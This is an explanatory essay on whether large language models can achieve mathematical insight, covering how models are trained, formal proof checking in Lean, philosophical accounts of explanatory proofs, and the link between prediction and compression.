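# Can large language models reach the kind of insight found in rigorous mathematics and theoretical computer science?

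## What is being asked, and about what kind of system?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next piece of a text. Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said in an interview for *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* (Castelvecchi, 2026) that as late as 2025, people suspected some fundamental obstruction would keep these models from ever going beyond their training data. In 2026, language models proved a series of famous conjectures in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But mathematicians want more than a correct proof. They also want to learn why the statement holds, and they use what they learn on other problems. Can a system first trained to predict text have that kind of understanding, and can its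 writing convey it to someone else?

### How language models work

A neural network consists of layers of simple units, joined by connections that each have a numerical strength, or weight. Text enters the first layer as numbers, each layer transforms the previous layer's output, and the last layer yields the probabilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), training algorithms adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes, and in the process the network comes to represent patterns, with more abstract ones in the deeper layers. Programmers do not write rules of grammar or algebra into the weights.

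In the first stage, pretraining, developers collect a very large body of existing text and split it into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the algorithm compares this prediction with the actual next token. If the model gave that token probability *p*, the usual measure of its error is −log *p*. For example, if "the square root of 2 is" is followed by "irrational", the error is 1 (with logarithms to base 2) if the model gave "irrational" a probability of 1/2, and about 6.6 if it gave it 1/100. The algorithm adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats this process over trillions of tokens. The sum of the errors over a text measures how many bits it takes to store that text with the model's help, so learning to predict text and learning to compress it are mathematically the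 same task.

To produce text, the model computes a probability for each possible next token. A program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text so far, and feeds the longer text back into the model.

Asperti, Naibo and Sacerdoti Coen (2026) point out in *Thinking Machines* that much of what a model learns about mathematics comes from this stage, through textbook exposition, the prose of research papers, and informal reasoning of every quality. One consequence is contamination, where a model may have seen a test problem or its solution before being tested on it.

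Later training changes what counts as success. In supervised fine-tuning, developers show the model inputs paired with good outputs, such as a theorem with a correct proof. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own attempts, each attempt is scored, and the algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of output more probable. The score can come from a second model that imitates human preferences. In reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, which can be used for mathematics and programming, the score comes from a checker, such as a program that tests whether a proof is valid. The model no longer has to match what a human author wrote next, because any route to an accepted answer is rewarded. Asperti and his co-authors note that the reward usually arrives only at the end, so the many intermediate steps of a long argument are not scored individually.

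Those intermediate steps matter because a model can write out its reasoning before its answer, in what is called a chain of thought. Every token the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can use the written steps as scratch paper. Given 17 × 24, a model can write down that 17 × 20 is 340 and 17 × 4 is 68, and then it only has to add them. Each token also adds a round of computation, so a longer chain means more computation on the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls models that work this way "reasoning systems" and reports that their largest gains are in mathematics, coding and science.

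### Proofs, informal and formal

A theorem is a statement that someone has proved from axioms and earlier theorems. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians think likely but have not proved. Despite its name, Fermat's Last Theorem was a conjecture for more than 350 years. It states that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. According to an account by Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, a German prize announced in 1908 drew 621 incorrect proofs in its first year. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993. Two months into the checking, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, and Wiles needed another year to close it, working partly with his former student Richard Taylor. The proof published in 1995 was 129 pages long.

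Wiles's proof is informal, meaning only that it is an argument in ordinary language and symbols for readers who can fill in the routine steps. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, a mathematician writes the numbers as 2*m* and 2*n* and observes that their sum is 2(*m* + *n*), without mentioning the distributive law. Even very careful proofs omit many such steps, and occasionally, as in Wiles's first version, one of them cannot be filled in.

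Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the definition of a formal proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of statements *A*₁, …, *Aₙ* in a formal language, where each *Aᵢ* either is an axiom or follows from two earlier statements, some *Aⱼ* and "*Aⱼ* implies *Aᵢ*". Checking such a list requires no mathematical judgement, so a computer can do it.

Lean is the programming language that mathematicians most often use for this purpose. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013, while he was at Microsoft. Its shared library of checked mathematics, Mathlib, grew out of work that began in 2017. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that Mathlib now holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions. Anyone who needs a standard inequality can cite it from the library instead of proving it again.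 The core of Lean is the kernel, a program that checks every step of a finished proof against the rules of logic. The check is the same whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof.

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, this establishes that the formal statement follows from the axioms, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. Whether the two match is the first of four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, asks about AI-generated Lean code in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because it ranges over Lean's natural numbers, which include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, though no proof of it could pass. An error that makes a statement easier to prove than intended does more harm, because Lean can then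 accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Buzzard can catch a mistake in two lines by eye, but the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and he had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the ones for the sporadic groups. Some mismatches are plainer. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and in around 38 cases the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

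Buzzard's remaining questions are whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly the statement in question, and whether the proof exploits a bug in the checker. Paulson (2026) gives an example of such an exploit in *Why is it all in the kernel?*. It is a Lean "refutation" of the Collatz conjecture, which says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. The refutation passed both Lean's kernel and an independent checker, but it relied on a bug. Lean's developers responded by adding checkers, one of which comes with a formal proof of its own consistency, assuming that set theory is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A proof that passes several such checkers is about as secure as anything in mathematics. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress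 in *From Solvers to Research* that experts must still judge whether it is important and new.

### Many attempts and one checker

With a reliable checker, a model that usually fails at a problem can still solve it by trying many times. If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, then 500 attempts contain at least one success with probability 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99 per cent. The checker picks out the success, and the failures use only computing time. In practice the gain is smaller, because a model tends to go wrong in the same places, so its attempts are not independent.

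Developers can also divide the work among many copies of a model. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of copies of Claude had written in 11 days. The first attempts failed because the copies lost track of the project. The successful one used a shared map of statements that recorded which results depended on which. The copies used the map to decide what to prove next, and Lean checked the proofs. The result has 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on the packing of spheres, which people wrote by hand, took about 20 years of human work. Claude had a simplified version of Wiles's argument to follow, so the project shows how well models can formalize a known proof but gives little evidence about whether they can find a new one. In reports of this kind, "the model" may mean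 many coordinated runs of a model, together with software and sometimes people.

### Theoretical computer science

Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computation can do and how much time, memory or other resources it requires. Its results are theorems, and their proofs look like proofs elsewhere in mathematics. The subject could not begin without an exact definition of computation, and Alan Turing supplied one in 1936. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (Gangloff, 2026) describes Turing as turning the practice of a human clerk who mechanically follows a rulebook into a mathematical object. With such a definition, one can prove that no program can perform certain tasks and that others require a minimum amount of some resource.

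Sorting is a good example of a problem that requires a minimum number of steps. Suppose a program must put *n* different items in order and can get information about them only by comparing two at a time. In the worst case, any such program needs at least log₂(*n*!) comparisons, where *n*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. This bound grows roughly like *n* log₂ *n*. The items can arrive in *n*! different orders, and the program must rearrange each one differently. A comparison has two possible outcomes, so *k* comparisons can produce at most 2*ᵏ* different sequences of outcomes. If 2*ᵏ* is smaller than *n*!, two different orders produce the same sequence, so the program rearranges both in the same way and sorts at least one of them wrongly. For example, five items can arrive in 120 orders, and six comparisons can distinguish at most 64, so at least seven are necessary.

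A computer could also prove the case of five items by checking that every procedure using six comparisons fails. That proof would be just as certain, but the counting argument gives the reader an idea that applies elsewhere, because it shows that the limit comes from the number of answers the program must tell apart and has little to do with sorting itself. A balance has three outcomes, so the same reader can replace 2*ᵏ* with 3*ᵏ* to work out how many weighings it takes to find one heavy coin among *n*.

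### Three questions in one

Can a language model, whose training starts with predicting text, understand why a result in mathematics or theoretical computer science holds, in the way that a good text conveys it? And can the model's own writing give a reader that understanding? Arguments about this often confuse three questions: whether a model can produce a correct proof, whether it understands the proof, and whether its text gives a reader understanding.

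Correctness is a property of the proof, so a checker can verify it without any information about the author. A claim that the model understands is about the model itself, and a single correct proof cannot establish it, just as a student's perfect recital of the sorting argument does not show that the student could handle the coins. The evidence has to come from what the model does with other problems or from a study of its internal workings. The obvious evidence of a reader's understanding is what the reader can do after reading the proof.

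None of these guarantees another. The exhaustive search through six-comparison procedures is correct but gives no one any insight. Generations of students have learned from printed textbooks, which understand nothing. An author may also understand a subject deeply and still write in a way that defeats most readers. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Terence Tao (2026), of the University of California, Los Angeles, reproduces the frustrated notes he made when he was young on a page by the analyst Jean Bourgain, whose papers he sought out much later. Tao distinguishes the generation and verification of a proof from its exposition (the writing that explains it) and its digestion (how other mathematicians absorb it into what they know). In August 2026 he warned that there might soon be a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain.

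By December 2026, the question of correctness had largely been answered yes. Models had proved some of the most famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers. Volunteers certified its formal proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The other two questions remain in dispute because understanding cannot be checked mechanically, as Lean's kernel checks a proof, and because people disagree about what would count as evidence of understanding in a machine, or about who is meant to read a proof that is 17 million lines of code. "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true," Buzzard said of the Riemann hypothesis, as quoted in McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026).

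## What do mathematicians mean by insight?

Mathematicians say that a proof gives insight when a reader learns more from it than that the theorem is true. They have never agreed on what else the reader must learn, but the difference is easy to see when two proofs of the same theorem exist and only one gives insight.

### The chessboard and the sorting problem

An 8×8 chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed has 62 squares. Can 31 dominoes, each the size of two neighbouring squares, cover the board?

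They cannot, and a computer can prove it by trying every possible placement. The program scans the board row by row until it finds an empty square. The domino on that square must point right or down, because no square above it or to its left is still empty. This leaves at most two choices for each of 31 dominoes, so there are at most 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) arrangements to try, and none of them covers the board.

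The other proof uses the colours of the board. Diagonally opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each and cannot tile the remaining board.

Asvin G., in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, uses this puzzle to show how a new idea helps a search. When one arrangement of dominoes fails, you learn almost nothing about whether another would work. Once you think of colour, a single count settles the matter. But neither the question nor the rules mention colour. Mathematicians often look for an invariant, a quantity that stays fixed whatever moves they try. This habit suggests what kind of thing to look for, but it doesn't supply the colours.

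The colouring argument also extends to other boards more easily than the search does. On a 10×10 board without two opposite corners, the program has to start again, with 49 dominoes and up to 2⁴⁹ (over 500 trillion) ways to proceed. The colouring argument only needs new numbers, 50 and 48. It also works if you remove any other two squares of the same colour. And it raises a question that someone who had only seen the exhaustive search would have had no reason to ask: what if the two missing squares have different colours? The counts are then equal, so the argument doesn't rule out a covering, and dominoes can always cover such an 8×8 board. There is a closed path that steps from neighbour to neighbour and visits every square once. Colours alternate along the path, so removing one black and one white square leaves stretches with an even number of squares, and you can lay dominoes along them.

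The sorting argument from the previous section shows the same contrast. Six yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 64 orders, but five items can arrive in 120, so six comparisons are too few. To prove this by search, a program would have to rule out every procedure with six comparisons. Each procedure chooses one of ten pairs to compare at up to 63 points, which makes 10⁶³ procedures, so the program could finish only by grouping equivalent ones together. The result would hold only for five items. The counting argument immediately extends to six items, which can arrive in 720 orders. Nine answers can distinguish at most 512 of them, so sorting six items takes at least ten comparisons.

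A search can find something that a good idea misses. The counting argument shows that at least 29 comparisons are necessary to sort 12 items, but an exhaustive computer search in the 1960s established that the minimum is 30. The counting argument doesn't explain the extra comparison. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) makes the general point that a proof that works only because a machine can check a huge number of cases may establish a fact without revealing any principle behind it.

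### Proofs that explain

It would be tempting to conclude that insight is just brevity. An example from Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, shows that it is not. The ancient mathematician Diophantus noted that 5 = 2² + 1² and 13 = 3² + 2², and that their product, 65, is also a sum of two squares, 8² + 1². This always happens, and school algebra proves it in a few lines. Multiply out both sides and you can confirm that

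(*a*² + *b*²)(*c*² + *d*²) = (*ac* − *bd*)² + (*ad* + *bc*)².

Every step is easy, yet the right-hand side seems to come from nowhere. Jeremy Avigad, a logician and philosopher of mathematics, contrasts this proof with one that uses the Gaussian integers, which are numbers *a* + *bi* where *a* and *b* are whole numbers and *i*² = −1. The norm of *a* + *bi* is *a*² + *b*², which equals (*a* + *bi*)(*a* − *bi*). Any correct calculation stays correct if you replace *i* by −*i* throughout, so the norm of a product is the product of the norms. A sum of two squares is a norm, so the product of two such sums is a norm too. The terms *ac* − *bd* and *ad* + *bc* are the two parts of the product (*a* + *bi*)(*c* + *di*).

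Philosophers call a proof explanatory if it shows why a statement is true, and not only that it is true. The distinction goes back at least to Aristotle, who separated demonstrations "of the fact" from demonstrations "of the reasoned fact", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* (2008) recounts. Proclus, a later Greek commentator, objected to Euclid's proof that the angles of a triangle add up to two right angles, which extends one side of the triangle and uses the angle outside it. The triangle has the same angle sum whether or not anyone extends a side, so Proclus did not think the outside angle could be the reason.

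In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner proposed an exact criterion for explanatory proofs. He argued that such a proof depends on a "characterizing property", which distinguishes something in the theorem from other members of its family. Varying the property should give a proof of a related theorem. The proof that uses Gaussian integers fits this criterion well. If we replace *i* with √−2, the same reasoning shows that if two numbers have the form *x*² + 2*y*², so does their product. For example, 3 = 1² + 2·1² and 11 = 3² + 2·1², and their product is 33 = 1² + 2·4².

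Gila Hanna brought the distinction into research on teaching. Smith (2004), in *A Forum for Researchers*, credits her with separating proofs that only prove from proofs that also explain. In *Challenges to the Importance of Proof*, Hanna argued that proof in the classroom serves mainly to promote understanding, and that this is also one of its key functions in mathematics itself. According to Loughborough University (2024), she also holds that a derivation that only manipulates formal symbols often fails to explain, because it gives no reason in terms of the underlying ideas.

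Steiner's criterion has not held up well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected in 1987 that whether a proof explains depends on the context. Johannes Hafner and Paolo Mancosu later found a proof in real analysis that mathematicians treat as explanatory but that does not fit the criterion. They also found that mathematicians' judgements conflict with Philip Kitcher's rival proposal that explanations unify many facts under few patterns of argument. Marc Lange, who has collected a wide range of examples, concludes that explanatory proofs share no single pattern. Some reveal a symmetry, for instance, and others reveal a simple feature of the problem that accounts for a simple result. Most of these accounts assume that explaining a mathematical fact always means giving a proof of it. *Mathematical Explanation Beyond Explanatory Proof* objects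 to this assumption, which it calls proof chauvinism.

So nobody can score a text for insight by checking it for one property. Another approach, which the encyclopedia calls internalist, ties explanation to the understanding it produces. The verdict then depends on the reader, but an experimenter can measure that understanding by giving readers new problems before and after they read a proof.

### Thurston and the product of mathematics

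In his widely quoted essay *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), the topologist and Fields Medallist William Thurston argued that what mathematicians produce is human understanding. His evidence included the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computation. Thurston thought that the controversy that followed had little to do with doubts about correctness, and that people who already knew the theorem was true still wanted to understand it.

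Thurston described understanding as more varied than a definition suggests. He listed ways to think about the derivative of a function: the slope of a tangent line, the speed at an instant, the best straight-line approximation near a point, what remains as you magnify its graph more and more, and a set of rules for manipulating symbols. The differences between these start to disappear when you translate them into precise definitions, so a student who can recite the formal definition may lack most of what a mathematician knows about derivatives.

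As a young man, Thurston quickly proved a series of major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry. Within a couple of years other mathematicians were leaving the field, although many interesting questions remained. Thurston partly blamed his papers. He had written them in a conventional, formidable style for readers who already shared his background, and newcomers found the key proofs hard to learn. He had assumed that people wanted answers, but found that they wanted to understand for themselves. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he instead gave many talks and sent lecture notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200. At a workshop in 1980, he could explain parts of one proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. Other parts were quick to explain to analysts but needed a lecture for topologists.

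Thurston's account of mathematics may not hold for other mathematicians. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that he was defending himself in his essay. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised speculative mathematics and used his work as an example, calling it "a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints". In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they warned that someone of his extraordinary ability should be careful about generalising from his own experience to the needs of others. Hanna and Brendan Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, compare his essay with the testimony of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital technology and describe mathematical practice very differently.

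These objections weaken the claim that understanding is *the* product of mathematics, which is partly a value judgement. They do less to weaken the narrower claim that a field can gain true theorems without gaining understanding, because the history of foliations is an example. *Truth, Beauty, and the Machine* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a machine produces a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would then have known that the theorem was true, but would still have had to discover everything that made Wiles's proof important. This view has wide support among mathematicians. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) notes that the Leiden Declaration, a 2026 statement on AI and mathematics, names both certainty and understanding as purposes of proof, and that 25 Fields medallists expressed a similar concern in an open letter.

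### Understanding as ability

Avigad proposes that understanding is a set of abilities. If a teacher says that a student understands complex analysis and you ask what that means, the teacher will probably describe the problems the student can solve and the theorems the student can apply correctly. Similarly, understanding the concept of a group (roughly, a system of symmetries) means being able to state the definition, recognise examples, tell different kinds apart and use theorems about them.

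Understanding a proof involves abilities beyond checking it. Avigad quotes Henri Poincaré, who observed in 1908 that most people, after verifying each step of a proof, still want to know why the steps come in that order and no other. A reader who knows this can see how someone might have found the proof, and could perhaps find others like it.

Avigad deliberately leaves open whether these abilities belong to a student, an expert, a computer program, a neural network or a whole community. His account can therefore be applied to a language model without first deciding whether the model is conscious or thinks as people do. An ability in Avigad's sense is hard to imitate by memorising answers, because it covers a range of variations and usually depends on other abilities, as adding long numbers depends on adding single digits. For example, a memorised answer to the chessboard puzzle does not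 help when the missing squares have different colours.

Asvin G. explains why new concepts matter so much among these abilities. If a proof has ten steps and each step offers a hundred options, there are 100¹⁰ possible paths, far too many to try. He defines a concept as anything that reshapes such a search. Some concepts only change which options a solver tries first, such as a chess player's feeling that a position is dangerous. Others add a new kind of move. In the eighteenth century, people in Königsberg wondered whether they could walk across each of the city's seven bridges exactly once, but trying routes didn't settle the question. Leonhard Euler noticed that a walker who enters a piece of land must also leave it, so every piece of land except the first and last needs an even number of bridges. All four pieces of land in Königsberg had an odd number, so the walk was impossible. Mathematicians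 now call this number the degree of a point in a network, and anyone can use it to settle any puzzle of this kind by counting.

On this view, concepts help minds compensate for limited computing power. People can hold only a handful of things in mind and make mistakes in long calculations, so they work hard to find ideas that keep the remaining search short. Appel and Haken's ideas reduced the four-colour problem to 1,482 configurations, which still took over a thousand hours of computer time to check. A later proof needed only 633, but mathematicians remained dissatisfied. Asvin G. suggests that a mind with more computing power might be content with fewer concepts and more calculation. If so, a machine's proof might lack ideas because the machine did not need them. But the number of paths multiplies with every step, so on a hard enough problem any machine runs out of computing power and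 needs concepts too.

Finding the right concept can be harder than proving the theorem. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis, a mathematician who left research to found a machine-learning company, describes one of his own best results, which took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The difficult part, for him, was sensing that something like the theorem should exist and building a framework in which it was easy to state. Mathematicians nevertheless give most credit for theorems. Bessis thinks this worked because people could hardly ever prove a major conjecture without inventing new concepts, so a proof was evidence of new concepts. He expects AI to break this link. *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* (2026) similarly argues that without the right definitions, even a correct proof is unlikely to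 add to mathematicians' understanding. If that is right, a list of theorems that models have proved cannot by itself show that the models form concepts.

### From a first proof to the textbook

Tao works out what mathematicians want by starting with a simple goal, to solve as many open problems as possible, and correcting it whenever it fails. That goal rewards wrong proofs, and mathematicians already receive a steady stream of supposed proofs of famous conjectures, so someone must verify them. But people may still not understand a verified proof, so someone must also explain it. Even a clear explanation changes little until other mathematicians digest the result, meaning they accept it and use it in their own work. Authors can help by describing their false starts as well as their successes.

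The last stage is to place the result in the standard theory. Mathematicians restate it in its natural generality, connect it to neighbouring results, and replace the first proof with the right one. Tao considers this the slowest and most valuable stage. In the nineteenth century, for example, Richard Dedekind published four versions of one proof in number theory, and Avigad finds it illuminating to study what Dedekind changed and why. Tao notes that language models depend on this work because it produced the well-organised theories in their training data.

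Tao expects unfinished work to pile up between the stages as AI makes proofs easier to produce. Machines can generate and check proofs quickly, but readable accounts take longer, and he finds current models' record at writing them mixed. Acceptance by other mathematicians takes longer still. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between establishing that a result is true and fully explaining it. Tao holds that mathematicians who cannot give a clear, expert-level talk about their result should not publish it, even if a computer has verified the proof. This rule concerns mathematicians' conduct and leaves open what machines can do.

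### Five abilities

These accounts disagree about a good deal, but between them they pick out five abilities that one can look for separately:

1. Finding the key idea. In the chessboard puzzle, this means thinking of colour when nothing in the question suggests it. Poincaré's readers want to see how someone could have done so.
2. Saying why the result holds. This is what Aristotle, Steiner and Hanna were after. A good answer picks out the imbalance between 32 and 30 and leaves aside the details that do no work.
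3. Carrying the idea to other problems, as when Steiner varies a proof to get a new theorem, or when someone who knows the sorting argument works out the case of six items.
4. Forming new concepts, such as Euler's degree or the definitions that Bessis values above his theorems.
5. Passing the understanding to a reader, which Thurston failed to do with foliations and which Tao's later stages depend on.

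This working definition treats insight as a matter of degree, and a person can have some of the abilities without the others. Thurston clearly had the first four when he wrote about foliations. A good teacher may explain an argument very well but have been unable to discover it, and a student may apply the counting argument to new cases without ever inventing a concept. There is also no reason to expect that a language model with some of these abilities will have the rest. People can meet the standard this definition sets, so it would be unfair to demand that a model invent something like Euler's degree every time it solves a problem.

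### Does insight belong to a proof, a mind or a community?

Steiner held that a proof explains a theorem by showing how it depends on a property, whether or not anyone reads the proof. If he was right, a machine could produce insight without understanding anything, and experts could check for that insight by examining the text. But the same proof can explain a theorem to some readers and not to others. The proof with Gaussian integers explains nothing to someone who has never met the number *i*, and Thurston's topologists and analysts needed quite different explanations of the same argument. Anyone who calls a proof explanatory therefore has to say, at least, which readers it is for.

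If insight belongs to a mind, then whether a machine has it depends on what the machine can do, and Avigad's account allows a machine to qualify. The first four abilities are insight of this kind. A machine could have all four and still explain its proofs poorly, especially if, as Asvin G. suggests, it needs fewer concepts than people do. To explain a proof well, it would also have to know which steps people find hard.

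A third view holds that insight belongs to a community. Thurston wrote that mathematical knowledge lived in people's minds and in the social fabric of their field, and that written documents only supported it. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls theorems and proofs the residue of mathematics, whose real product is an understanding that each reader must rebuild. On this view, a machine cannot deliver insight just by publishing a proof, because the insight exists only once people have understood it. Collas says that he uses "understanding" to mean human understanding and leaves aside whether a machine could have its own, so his conclusion about machines depends partly on that definition.

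Thurston's own history also makes it hard to accept that only a community can have insight. He understood three-dimensional spaces in a new way for years before other topologists did. During that time, he wrote, "the infrastructure was in my head, not in the mathematical community". It seems more natural to say that he had the insight and the community acquired it later. The community still matters a great deal because it preserves ideas and finds new uses for them. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* argues that methods spread only through minds, so an idea nobody understands cannot be applied to the next problem. That has been true so far, but it would stop being true if one model could use a method from another model's proof to solve a new problem before any person had understood either the proof or the solution.

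## Could learning to compress text produce understanding?

Some researchers think that learning to predict text could be enough to give a language model mathematical ideas. They argue that predicting a text well amounts to compressing it into few bits, and that the regularities in a mathematical text come from the ideas behind it. A model that compresses the text into very few bits would then have to contain those ideas. Training pushes models toward this kind of compression, and a model that can also apply the ideas to new text has at least some of the abilities that make up insight.

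Only the link between prediction and storage is a theorem. The rest needs testing.

### From probabilities to bits

Suppose you want to send a friend a text in as few bits as possible, and you both have the same language model. The model gives each token *xᵢ* a probability that depends on the tokens before it. Its average error over a text of *N* tokens is the cross-entropy loss,

*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ log₂ *p*(*xᵢ* | *x*₁, …, *xᵢ*₋₁),

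and a method from the 1970s, arithmetic coding, turns the same probabilities into a code of almost exactly *N* × *L* bits.

It works by narrowing an interval. You start with the numbers from 0 to 1 and divide them among the possible first tokens, giving each token a share equal to its probability. You keep the share of the token that actually occurs, divide that among the possible second tokens, and so on. Suppose a text has three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2. The first token might leave you with the interval from 0 to 0.5, the second with the last quarter of that, from 0.375 to 0.5, and the third with the lower half of what remains, from 0.375 to 0.4375. In binary, the numbers in this interval are exactly those that begin 0.0110, so you send 0110. Your friend's model computes the same probabilities, so your friend can draw the same intervals and read off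 the tokens. The four bits you sent equal the sum of the three errors, 1 + 2 + 1. The final interval rarely matches a string of bits exactly, but this adds less than two bits for the whole text.

Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, tried this with Chinchilla 70B, a model with 70 billion weights. It compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 8.3 per cent of their original size, compared with 32.3 per cent for the common program gzip. Although Chinchilla had learned mainly from text, it also compressed small image patches to 48.0 per cent and recorded speech to 21.0 per cent (the paper's abstract gives 43.4 and 16.4). The specialised formats reached 58.5 per cent for images (PNG) and 30.3 per cent for speech (FLAC). So the model had learned ways of finding patterns that also work on other kinds of data.

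These figures assume that your friend already has the model. If you have to send the weights too, the total comes to about 140 times the size of the original file. You can avoid sending them if you and your friend start with identical untrained networks, code each piece of text with the current version, and then both train on that piece. The length of the whole message is then the sum of the losses along the way. This also shows why memorising is of limited use in pretraining. If each passage appears only once, you code each token before the model can store it, so the model saves bits only through what carries over from earlier text.

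### The price of a missing lemma

In any network of points and lines, the degrees of the points add up to twice the number of lines, because every line has two ends. Suppose a textbook lists degrees that add up to 1,046 and continues "so the number of lines is". A model that has learned this rule can work out 523. It might give the token 523 a probability of 1/2 and leave the rest for other continuations, so encoding 523 would take 1 bit. A model that hasn't learned the rule can predict only that a number comes next. If it spreads its probability evenly over a thousand candidates, 523 gets a probability of 1/1000, and encoding it takes log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits.

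The lemma saves nine bits every time it settles a step like this. But it also takes up room in the model. If storing it takes 2,000 bits, it pays for itself after 223 uses. The minimum description length principle, which the information theorist Jorma Rissanen developed, turns this trade-off into a rule for choosing between explanations. The best hypothesis *H* for data *x* is the one that minimises

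*L*(*H*) − log₂ *P*(*x* | *H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and the other term is the cost of the data once you have it. A complicated hypothesis has to earn its length.

The same trade-off applies to arithmetic. In the 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern points out that a network could store tens of thousands of sums as a table in the space that a general method of addition would take. The table works better for a small body of text but not for text from the whole internet, because there are about 10¹² pairs of numbers with up to six digits. Gwern argues that, past some point, the simplest model that predicts arithmetic well is arithmetic itself.

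Predicting a text may even require ideas that its writer did not use. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the example of a murder mystery that reveals the criminal near the end. To predict the name, a model must work it out from the evidence. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) observe in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that the novelist never had to do this, and could choose the murderer first and invent the evidence afterwards. They tested the point with sequences of eight symbols, in which a table sets the probability of each symbol given the one before it. The model saw part of the table and then a sequence. To predict well, it had to look up the entries it could see and estimate the hidden ones from the sequence so far. It learned to do both, although the program that produced the sequences never estimated anything.

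Another experiment by Finzi and colleagues makes it harder to equate better compression with more understanding. They trained some models on chess games written as the moves followed by the final position, and others on the same games with the final position first. The position-first models ended with a higher loss because they had to infer how each game reached its final position, but the researchers estimated that these models had learned more structure. After further training on new tasks, they matched the other models on chess puzzles and were clearly better at judging who was winning. A low loss can mean just that the text was easy to predict, so comparing losses is informative when the models were trained on the same text in the same form.

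### Comprehension as compression

The underlying idea dates from the 1960s, when Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently proposed measuring the information in an object *x* by the length of the shortest program that prints it. Mathematicians call this length the Kolmogorov complexity, *K*(*x*). A string of a million zeros has a tiny complexity, and so do the first million digits of π, because a short program can compute them. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program can do much better than to include the whole record. Changing the programming language changes *K* by at most a constant. No algorithm can compute *K*(*x*) for every *x*.

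Solomonoff used the same idea for prediction. His ideal predictor, which is impossible to compute, averages the forecasts of all possible programs and gives a program of *k* bits the weight 2⁻ᵏ. If some rule of 1,000 bits predicts a text well, Solomonoff's predictor needs at most 1,000 bits more than that rule to encode the text, however long the text is. So it eventually does about as well as any theory that a computer could use, even if nobody knows in advance which theory is right.

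Chaitin (2002), in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, used this mathematics to argue that comprehension is compression, meaning that we understand many facts by deriving them from few assumptions. On this view, a theory is a program that outputs the data, and a theory as long as the data explains nothing. Chaitin (2003) applied the idea to mathematics as well as physics. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of ideal agents, backed it in 2006 by setting up a cash prize for compressing a sample of Wikipedia.

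Sutskever applied it to neural networks in a lecture at the Simons Institute in Berkeley, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI co-founder explains the secret sauce behind unsupervised learning*. He discussed why learning from raw data, with no labels or answers, should help with other tasks at all. If two datasets share structure, a good enough compressor of both will use what it finds in one to shorten the other. For example, a model that has learned about degrees from books on networks can use fewer bits to encode papers about computer chips. This is close to the third of the five abilities, carrying an idea to other problems.

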